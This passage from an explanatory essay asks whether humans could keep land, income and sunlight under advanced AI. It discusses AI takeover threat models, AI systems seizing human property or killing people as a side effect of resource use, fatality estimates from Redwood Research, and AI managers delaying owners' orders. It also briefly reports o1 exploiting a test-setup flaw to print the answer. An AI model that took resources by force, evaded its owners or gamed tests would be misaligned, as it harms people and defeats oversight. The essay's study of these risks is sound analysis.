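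This sum leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing a gain less the later it comes. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.01 = 300, which is less than the gain from attack. The result therefore depends on how much trade brings in per year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, trade worth 40 a year to an AI system is worth 40/0.05 = 800 today. The system would gain by seizing human property if it expected more than 800 from doing so, after allowing for the damage and the risk of defeat.

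Those allowances can be large. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 per cent of the total from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less religious conflict today, and Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

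Yudkowsky's point about European settlers still applies, because people's land may be worth more than trade with them. In a discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one commenter argued that a superintelligence that could coerce people would not need to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could win with little loss or risk. They think only an extremely powerful AI could do that, since people who were losing could still destroy what they owned. They also concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

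Under Salib and Goldstein's argument, trade in existing resources keeps the peace only until those resources have changed hands. After that, humans need useful work to offer AI systems. Renting out land instead of selling it does not solve this, because an AI tenant could save the rent by seizing the land and would still have the same use of it. People who only own things therefore depend on Hanson's argument about law.

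Giving AI systems property rights would also create some of the wealth that shrinks the human share. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems could use this wealth to become more dangerous. They would grant the rights only on the condition that AI systems do not use their wealth to increase their ability to harm people, and they would not let AI systems copy or improve themselves freely. In their model, AI systems strong enough to threaten people but not to win easily would attack if they had no rights, so granting rights cannot make conflict more likely. But it could make a later conflict worse if the AI systems grew stronger during the peace.

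### How owners could lose control through politics

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human owners could also lose their position through ordinary competition, without anyone seizing their property. Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd.

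AI would gradually remove this dependence. Companies that required human approval for every decision would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would automate for fear of falling behind other countries. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend and strikes would lose their force. Companies that profited from automation could use the money to lobby for rules that favoured more automation. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

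Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. People live well on dividends or a state income, but they control a shrinking share of the economy, as in the later rows of the table. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies find it more profitable to supply AI systems than people.

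*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases a similar argument on states that depend on revenue from oil and minerals. A government that taxes its people's work gains revenue by building schools, roads and honest courts, while one that depends on oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port. Many resource-rich countries have poorer populations than their resources would suggest, which economists call the resource curse.

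Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on other states. Once most tax revenue comes from AI companies, governments no longer earn back what they spend on education. People without work have no money to make demands with, and a government that taxes its AI companies to support them may fall behind one that does not. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so a rise in the share from company taxes towards those levels would be a warning sign.

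But resource states differ widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt.

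Norway shows how well things can go. When Drago and Laine wrote, its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but no country has yet had to stay democratic when it didn't need its people's work. The Norwegian state still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its army and oil industry still need Norwegians.

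#### Objections and replies

People without an income might revolt, as Oman's rulers feared. Drago and Laine reply that AI would let a government detect nearly every serious threat, and that armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it has passed.

Others expect AI to make everybody so rich that losing power hardly matters. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would keep many people comfortable. But they argue that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit, and that people without power could not defend what they received. They think AI might eventually help people cooperate on a huge scale and escape these pressures, but they expect it to replace workers first.

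The order of events matters for voters too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people would still have votes while they were losing their jobs. They could use those votes to tax AI companies, limit data centres or write a citizens' dividend into the constitution while governments still needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people might not act in time, because rapid growth would hide how much influence they were losing.

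### A few human owners, or AI in control

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that humanity could live as a rentier class, on the income from property it does nothing to run, and that this is perhaps the nearest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But it argues that ownership is not a reliable safeguard against disempowerment. Drago and Laine expect money to buy more than ever, because an owner could turn it directly into skilled AI labour, and they expect whoever holds capital when AI arrives to have a permanent advantage. The two views could both be right if capital gives some humans a lasting advantage over others but doesn't ensure that humans stay in charge.

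An economy controlled by a few human owners could look much like one controlled by AI, because the same people might hold the shares in both. An owner could test who is in control by giving an order that would lose the company money, such as handing half its land to a town. The owner is in control if the AI managers carry out the order, but has only legal ownership if they find reasons to delay or if the owner can't tell whether they obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues think human oversight could fail simply because AI does too much work, too fast, for anyone to follow.

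A person without property might get nothing, whether humans or AI systems control the economy. But human owners need clean air and food, have relatives and often want human company, so they would have reasons to keep the Earth habitable and to pay some people for their services. Other people can also tax them, persuade them or overthrow them, at least until the owners have automated armies. An economy under AI control would lack these safeguards unless the AI systems cared about people. Human control doesn't guarantee kindness either, as the conduct of Equatorial Guinea's rulers shows.

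### Ways of spreading ownership

A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, is the simplest way to share the income from AI. It doesn't change who owns the property, so recipients depend on a decision that each new government can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also shifts the burden onto the state. When citizens live on state payments instead of funding the state through taxes, they lose leverage over the government and it gains leverage over them. The scheme would work only if voters could still remove a government that cut the payments, and if countries cooperated enough to stop AI companies from moving away.

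A public fund is harder to abolish because it holds assets of its own. Norway's fund holds about $300,000 per citizen, so paying out 3 per cent a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. Divided among everyone in the world, the same fund would hold about $200 per person and pay each $6 a year. A national fund doesn't pay foreigners, and countries without AI companies would have little to put in their own funds.

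Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. If people had to live on such a fund, the constitution would have to protect the payments as well as the capital, and the government would have to obey the courts.

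Individual accounts would put the assets in people's own hands. Some critics of capitalism favour a "property-owning democracy", which *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* describes as distributing capital more widely in advance instead of trying to correct inequality afterwards. A Common Dreams essay (2019) proposes that the central bank give every baby a trust fund and top it up from time to time. The weakness of such accounts is that people in need will sell their assets. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and much of the country's industry ended up with a small group of owners.

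The same essay proposes banning all trade in shares and giving each new employee of a company one share and one vote. This would stop shares from becoming concentrated among a few people, but a company run by AI would have no employees and therefore no human shareholders. The shares would have to come with citizenship or birth instead of a job.

The United States tried something close to this in Alaska. In 1971 it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives, many of whom lived by hunting and fishing, by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to corporations they owned. The law barred them from selling their shares for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. More than fifty years later, Alaska Natives still largely own the corporations. But children born after the settlement received no shares unless they inherited them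 or existing shareholders voted to issue more. A lasting scheme would need both a limit on sales and a share for every newborn.

Even secure shares may give their owners little control. Tax Research UK's *I was asked recently to discuss employee share ownership schemes* (2026) argues that employees with a small stake may get dividends but almost never influence what the company does. Millions of citizens with one share each would be in the same position unless they voted together. If a fund voted for them, they would need some way to dismiss its managers.

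Spreading control of AI itself might help with this. After writing about the intelligence curse, Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which built AI models aligned with their individual users. According to MATS's *Luke Drago*, the company has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI firm. A personal AI could earn money for its user or check what a company's managers were doing. It would still need computing power, so people who had to rent hardware would depend on its owners.

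Any of these schemes is vulnerable to rising land prices if it pays a fixed sum or holds only company shares. A fund that owned farmland, housing and power stations could supply its members directly and rent the rest to AI companies. The law would have to stop the fund from selling too much of its land, even when AI companies offered more than any human tenant could.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments will redistribute wealth on this scale. They cite the history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Norway and Alaska, however, claimed a share of new oil income before private owners had come to regard it as theirs, rather than taking fortunes from existing owners. Governments could do the same with AI, since most of its profits lie in the future, but this will get harder as AI companies grow richer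 and need fewer people.

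## Would AI leave humans a place to live?

Owning land would help people only if the land stayed fit to live on. Foragers kept their land where farmers could not use it or did not want it, or where laws or threats kept farmers out. Each of these conditions might also protect humans from machines.

### Places that suit people but not machines

People need breathable air, mild temperatures and fresh water, and their crops need soil, rain and months without hard frost. Data centres, which house AI's computers, need none of this, except that some use water for cooling. They need a lot of electricity, a way to get rid of heat and a fast data connection. Factories need ore, power and transport. Solar panels work best under clear skies, so deserts that produce almost no food are excellent sites for them, and they work even better in space, where there are no clouds.

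Machines can therefore use many places that people cannot, while places that only people can use are much harder to find. The best candidate is wet, cloudy farmland, where solar panels produce less and damp air corrodes metal, but machines could use air conditioning and nuclear power there. Farmers stayed out of the Rhine-Meuse wetlands as long as they didn't know how to live there, and AGI could quickly learn how to use difficult land.

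That leaves land that machines could use but might not take because they have better land elsewhere, such as empty desert. But a wheat field is no less profitable to take when there is empty desert, and machines would just fill the desert first.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, makes a similar point about energy in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI indifferent to people could take energy from both the Sun and the living matter on Earth, as long as the living matter gave more energy than harvesting it used. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, an AI could burn all life on Earth only once, for about ten days' worth of sunlight, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo even that small gain.

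### The competition so far

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The full report, IEA (2026), puts this at slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The agency expected about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 per cent. Its November outlook put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

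This takes very little land. If solar farms supplied all 1,000 terawatt-hours at an average of 10 watts per square metre, they would cover about 11,400 square kilometres, roughly the size of Qatar. Even if every panel stood on a field, farmers would lose less than a thousandth of the world's roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland.

Competition is much stronger in some places. The IEA projects that data centres will account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, and more than half in Japan. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news item on the November outlook, reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, the planned projects would need more power than current peak demand there.

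Companies will not build all of these projects. Some communities oppose them, and developers are waiting for grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips. The IEA explains that data centres can lower electricity prices where power stations have spare capacity, because more customers then share the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, regulators decide who pays for the new lines. So people still control the boundary between the human and AI economies through planning offices and electricity tariffs.

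### Heat on Earth

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat grows in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computation. This is true of a given technology, but the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Total energy use still rose because people gave AI more tasks and much more demanding ones.

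If AI's energy use kept growing for long enough, its waste heat would noticeably warm the planet. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy. Releasing heat equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 terawatts, would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C, and by more once ice melted and the air grew moister. Data centres used an average of only 0.055 terawatts in 2025. Their use would reach 1,200 terawatts after about 72 years if it doubled every five years, or after about 14 years if it doubled every year.

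Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion or nuclear plants, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. An AI economy that kept growing on Earth would therefore affect people by either adding heat or taking up land. It would also have a good reason to move its growth into space, where it could add radiators without limit. That seems good for people, although the economy would still have reason to use the Sun's energy.

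### What it would cost to spare Earth's sunlight

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be impractical, so later work, including *Dyson Spheres* (2020), considers a swarm of separate objects in orbit. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg sketched how to build such a swarm by dismantling Mercury. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, and the job would take about 31 years. Most of the material would move in the last four years, so people on Earth might see little change in their sunlight for more than two decades.

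A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave Earth dark unless its operators left a gap. To find the cost, imagine a sphere around the Sun with a radius equal to Earth's distance, d. Earth, with radius R, covers a disc on that sphere. Its share of the sunlight is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or slightly less than half a billionth.

This assumes that collectors can steer out of the way as Earth moves. If they can't, they must stay out of the whole band that Earth's disc sweeps in a year. The band is 2πd long and 2R wide, so its share is

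(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about 94,000 times as much, because the band keeps Earth's entire orbit clear, although Earth occupies only one part of it at a time.

Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, though it is over 100 times as wide as Earth. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, the gap needed to keep the whole Sun visible from Earth would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, and a permanent band would take up about 0.7 per cent. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, and more collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch it. Every ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, so only collectors light enough to hover on the pressure of sunlight could stay out of the band.

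A swarm would thus have to give up at least half a billionth of the Sun's output to keep Earth lit. A clumsy design would lose far more, but a swarm that steers well would lose little more than that minimum. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that collectors need more elaborate manoeuvres to avoid shading one another as their number grows. Operators who had solved that problem could probably avoid shading Earth too.

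### Why a tiny cost might still go unpaid

Yudkowsky wrote the essay containing his hotdog example mainly to refute people who infer from such numbers that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone. He converts the fraction into money, using the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is about $77. Arnault could send a stranger that amount without noticing, but he would need some reason beyond being rich to do it.

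An AI that wasted sunlight at random would be unlikely to leave any for Earth. If Arnault gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more possible uses for $77 than that, so any particular use would be unlikely to receive a gift.

The argument requires an AI that wants all the sunlight instead of a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to end up building one, because if an AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and make another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test's setup, used it to start the program, and had the program print the answer.

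Persistence at a task is weak evidence about what else an AI might value, since a very ambitious person can also refuse to steal. But the point about selection is stronger if there are many AI systems, because a few ambitious ones could take the sunlight that the contented ones left alone, which would be enough to darken the Earth.

The comparison with Arnault makes the request look odder than it is, because humans would be asking AI not to take sunlight they already have. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 would also never steal it from him. But an agent with no concern for the stranger would see no difference between the two. Yudkowsky seems right in his narrow conclusion that people aren't safe from an agent with no reason to spare them, even if sparing them would require little sacrifice. He also says that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a small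 solar system.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference about whether people live would matter more than that gain. He therefore thinks Soares should have argued about whether AI would have such a preference.

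Christiano thinks AI would plausibly leave humans a place to live. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on wild places, on strangers they mostly don't care about and on gods they doubt exist. Preferences form in messy ways, and humans would have created the AI and dealt with it for years, so it could easily end up caring about them slightly, which could help or harm them.

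Christiano also thinks the worry should be Earth's climate rather than the Sun. By-products of very fast industrial growth could ruin the climate long before a swarm was finished. Growing slowly enough to avoid this would probably cause a delay of about a month. Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He expects a delay of less than a month, and very likely less than a year. By his estimate, the AI systems would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach.

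Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He puts the chance that a slight motive would fail at about 20 per cent, which leaves roughly 70 per cent for a motive that exists and works. He lists several ways it could fail:

- The AI might be impatient. If it valued resources 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would cost it about 0.4 per cent, millions of times more than a billionth.
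- Several AI systems might be racing. If each doubled its industry every year, one that paused for a month would end up about 6 per cent smaller than its rivals. If they doubled every month, it would be half their size.
- The AI might never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on their smallest wishes.

Racing seems the most serious of these, because it could kill people even if every AI involved would rather they lived. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. The Hadza lost much of their land to similar crowding. To protect people, AI systems that cared slightly about them would then also need an agreement that made all the systems slow down.

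Soares instead objects that making an AI care slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values altogether. He and Yudkowsky develop this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that humans care a little about all sorts of odd things, but doubt that an AI would pick up a preference from every idea in its training data. They also argue that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target", since an AI might want something like humans to exist and be happiest with a crude imitation. Soares compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would happily redesign it to remove animal suffering.

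The two sides roughly agree about the cost, but disagree about how often training would produce what people would recognise as concern. No experiment has settled this, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and speculative. Still, the "random gift" argument looks weaker for humanity than for Arnault's stranger. AI systems learn from human writing, in which human lives matter a great deal, so they would not be choosing humans blindly from billions of possible causes.

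Soares thinks an AI would also have a reason other than energy to kill people, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Watching them forever might seem harder than getting rid of them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the same comments that guarding them would take few resources, because several superintelligent AI police for every human would not use much energy compared with the humans' bodies.

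Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die and there would be a one in four chance of extinction. These figures include people killed during the takeover. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks the outcome would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he expects people to fight back rather than do nothing while growing industry killed them off.

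### Bargains and existing law

Humans might not need AI to care about them if they could make a deal early enough. Suppose humans offered AI systems the rest of the solar system and kept only Earth and its sunlight. An AI that attacked would gain at most another half a billionth of the Sun's output. If it had even a one in a billion chance of losing everything in the attack, it would do better to accept the deal.

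The sum is encouraging, but it leaves out that taking Earth would save the AI time and remove a possible rival. Once people could no longer hurt the AI, taking Earth would also carry almost no risk for it, so the deal has to hold even after the conditions that made it attractive are gone. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, told Wiblin in an interview that developers should train AI to be very averse to risk, pay it for its work, and create institutions that let humans and AI make credible contracts. A risk-averse AI would prefer a safe share of the solar system to a gamble on all of it.

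Others might also reward an AI for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt and Christiano take seriously the idea that an AI could spare humans because it expects to meet aliens who care whether it did, or because distant civilisations it will never meet would reward such behaviour if they could predict it. Soares finds most of these arguments implausible, though he accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. People cannot rely on any of this, since they cannot check whether such aliens or civilisations exist.

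Existing human law could make Earth a refuge without any AI having to decide to create one. Nearly all habitable land lies inside a state and has an owner or recognised users. If AI systems developed under human law and continued to obey it, they would need permission to build on most of that land.

But land law does not cover everything that makes land habitable. In England, the owner of a building can gain a right to the light through its windows after 20 years and then stop a neighbour from blocking it. Nobody has such a right against a solar collector 90 million kilometres away. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space and requires them to consult others before activities that might cause harmful interference there. It does not guarantee Earth's sunlight, because nobody could have blocked it in 1967. Governments could add a right to sunlight now at almost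 no cost, long before any company invests in a swarm.

### Staying alive and living well

Keeping people alive takes much less energy than keeping the Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would sustain eight billion people. That counts only the energy in their food. Growing the food indoors would take 80 terawatts if machines turned 1 per cent of the electricity into edible calories.

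| | Power needed | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The energy in everyone's food | 0.8 terawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Electricity to grow that food indoors | 80 terawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Feeding people in shelters would take about 2,000 times less energy than leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI that cared only whether people were alive would have little reason to leave Earth the rest of that energy. Redwood Research describes how an AI only slightly motivated to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts this as death for anyone who would not have agreed to it.

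People in a shelter would persist as a population but have no autonomy. They could not decide how many children the shelter had room for, open its doors, or repair the lamps if the AI stopped maintaining them. They would depend on the AI as the San depended on whoever ran their borehole. People on an intact Earth would be in a similar position if AI systems controlled the swarm, because those systems could close the gap they had left in it.

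This also weakens the argument that an AI would keep humans alive because doing so would take few of its resources. Forms of survival that take fewer resources require less concern for humans, but they are also further from what people want. An AI willing to use a trillionth of its resources might keep everyone alive without preserving anything of the world they knew.

### What a deliberate refuge would require

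North Sentinel Island has a clear boundary, patrols to guard it, and a state with little to gain from landing there. A refuge from AI would need all of these, and its boundary would have to extend beyond the land to include the air, the sea, low orbits and the path of incoming sunlight.

A human refuge on part of the Earth would still be exposed to warming and pollution from elsewhere. If people kept Europe and machines filled the other continents with fusion plants, Europe would warm with the rest of the planet. The IEA forecasts that carbon dioxide from data centres will rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), though it projects that they will produce only about 2 per cent of the electricity industry's emissions in 2035. But machines don't breathe, so an economy run by them would not itself need clean air. Protecting the refuge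 would therefore require limits that apply to the whole planet, such as a cap on total waste heat.

Collectors around the Sun would shade Earth gradually as their total area grew. If they orbit at random and sometimes block one another, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* gives the share of sunlight they catch as 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is their total area divided by the area of a sphere at their distance from the Sun. They catch about 1 per cent when τ is 0.01 and 63 per cent when τ is 1, which leaves Earth with 37 per cent of its sunlight. A treaty could limit the shading to far less than that, and people could check compliance with a light meter. The operators would also have to keep clear the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth for as long as the swarm lasted, because broken collectors would drift into it.

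Besides leaving a gap for sunlight, the swarm would have to point its radiators away from Earth. The energy its collectors catch leaves as infrared heat after the computers use it. A swarm that used all its energy on the spot and radiated evenly would send Earth about as much heat as the Sun does now. Without a gap, this heat might keep Earth from freezing, contrary to what Soares expects, but Earth would be dark, and crops cannot grow on infrared. With a gap, Earth would get the infrared on top of its normal sunlight, which would raise its average temperature by roughly 50 °C.

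Someone would have to enforce these limits against AI systems that tried to break them. Humans could not do it alone if they were far weaker, so the enforcers would probably be AI too. Shulman's police would be affordable, but police strong enough to keep out every other AI could also confine the people they protect. Several enforcers with separate interests would be safer than one, if each could see what the others were doing and gained something by reporting a breach.

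The enforcers would also need a reason to keep protecting the refuge. If they did it for payment, the refuge would last only while people could pay, much as the Hadza's patrols depend on companies that want carbon credits. Concern for humans would be a better reason, if it survived each new generation of AI. Hanson's shared law might also work, if breaking it to take Earth would make the AI systems' other agreements less secure.

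The pressure on the refuge would probably change over time. Inventions such as pumps and drills made foragers' land more attractive over the centuries. Earth, by contrast, might be most attractive to AI near the beginning, when it has all the factories, mines and power stations, and a month's delay could decide which system gets ahead. Once machines had spread to other stars, the light falling on Earth would be a much smaller part of what they owned, and they would give up even less by sparing it. People would therefore need the strongest protection in the first few decades, and would need to arrange it beforehand, while they still run the planning offices.

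## Could humans be absorbed into an AI economy?

Foragers who could not hold their land could sometimes learn to farm and marry into the farming population that was taking it. Their children grew up as farmers, so the foragers disappeared as a separate people but left descendants.

Humans could not join an AI economy the way foragers have joined farming societies. A forager who learned to farm might become as productive as any other farmer, but no amount of training would let a person think thousands of times faster or make copies of themselves. People also cannot have children with AI systems, and they would have no new language to adopt, because AI systems learned ours. In Aoki's model of foragers and farmers, the rate of conversion would be close to zero. Humanity would not lose members the way the Agta lose women to lowland families, but people who ran short of land or income would have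 no other society to join.

Humans would have to find some substitute for joining an AI economy. They could alter themselves until they could compete, or stay as they are and let AI decide for them. Some writers propose counting AI systems as humanity's children.

### Changing the human

People who work with AI spend much of their time typing and reading. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a computer, might save some of that time. At Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, a surgical robot inserts threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and software works out which movement the user intends. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor this way. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Musk thinks this technology points to a future in which humans and machines become one.

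So far the implant is for people with paralysis. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators have let Neuralink start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible. Neuralink had worked with just over 30 participants by November 2026. The implant restores some of the control over a computer that other people have with their hands, which is far short of making a healthy worker more productive.

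Even a perfect interface would leave the brain at its old speed. Suppose a worker spends a share p of each job exchanging information with machines, and an interface makes that part k times faster. The job then takes

(1 − p) + p/k

of the time it took before. If p is a quarter and k is enormous, the job takes three quarters as long, so the worker produces a third more. An AI system that does the whole job in a second would still be far ahead.

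Drugs, gene editing or embryo selection might improve the brain itself. Some companies already rank embryos from fertility treatment by predicted intelligence, but the likely gain is a few IQ points, and a child takes about two decades to grow up. If each generation were twice as productive as its parents, which is well beyond anything now possible, productivity would grow by 2.8 per cent a year, assuming 25 years per generation. If the world's computing power doubled every three years, it would grow more than 300-fold over the same 25 years.

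An enhanced person could add something to an AI system's work and still not be worth employing. Suppose an AI system earns its owner $100 an hour alone and $110 when it works with an enhanced person. If the person needs $15 an hour to live on, the owner makes more money without them. Something similar happened in chess. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but chess programs are now so good that human help rarely adds anything.

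#### Brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain entirely. Researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as the brain does. Faster hardware would make the emulation think faster, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it, so it would have AI's main advantages over people.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulating a brain requires a fine enough scan, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and the computing power to run it. They put the chance of success by 2064 at about 50 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Scanning is still a serious obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) explains that non-invasive methods such as fMRI cannot pick out individual neurons, so researchers have to use invasive ones. In 2024 scientists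 published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is only part of what an emulation needs.

AI might speed up brain emulation research enormously, so a date predicted in 2008 is a poor guide. But AI that could do this would probably be close to AGI, and emulations would then enter an economy full of AI workers designed for their jobs. An emulated accountant would also have to run the parts of the brain that control balance and hunger. If the emulation needed 100 times as much computing as an AI accountant, it could earn at most 1 per cent of its running costs. Its owner could remove whatever the job did not require, but it is hard to say how much of the person would be left.

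Some people in the AI industry seem to expect uploading. In the Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026), a guest at a Silicon Valley dinner paraphrases the host as telling his guests, all AI workers, that theirs was the last generation that would need to have children biologically. People disagree about whether an uploaded person has survived. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations, and Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson simply assumes emulations are as human as anyone else and writes almost nothing about the lives of biological people.

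#### Who would persist

People with implants or edited genes would still be human, and so would their children. They would keep their livelihood only while the enhancements let them earn more than their living costs, and the autonomy of those with implants would depend partly on who controlled the software. Whether people would survive emulation at all depends on whether a copy counts as the person copied.

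The first people to get implants would presumably choose freely, but later nobody might hire a person without one. Surgeons can probably remove an implant, but parents cannot undo a genetic change they have passed on. Emulation is likely to be irreversible, because scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it would probably destroy it.

People who stayed unenhanced could also be worse off for having enhanced neighbours, who would want the same houses, schools and farmland and could pay more for them. Aoki's foragers may similarly have suffered most from competition with converts.

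### Letting AI decide

People can hand over decisions to AI without surgery, and they are already doing so on a small scale through personal AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to anyone paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. That figure doesn't measure how many decisions they let Muse make, and any of them can still disconnect it.

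#### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, a public quarrel broke out over whether AI should also take over decisions for society. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

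Mills took the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from his public remarks. In February he said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Mills also reported that Amodei expected people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

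Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared AI rule to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it was often desirable for AI to do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI that builds the next generation of AI.

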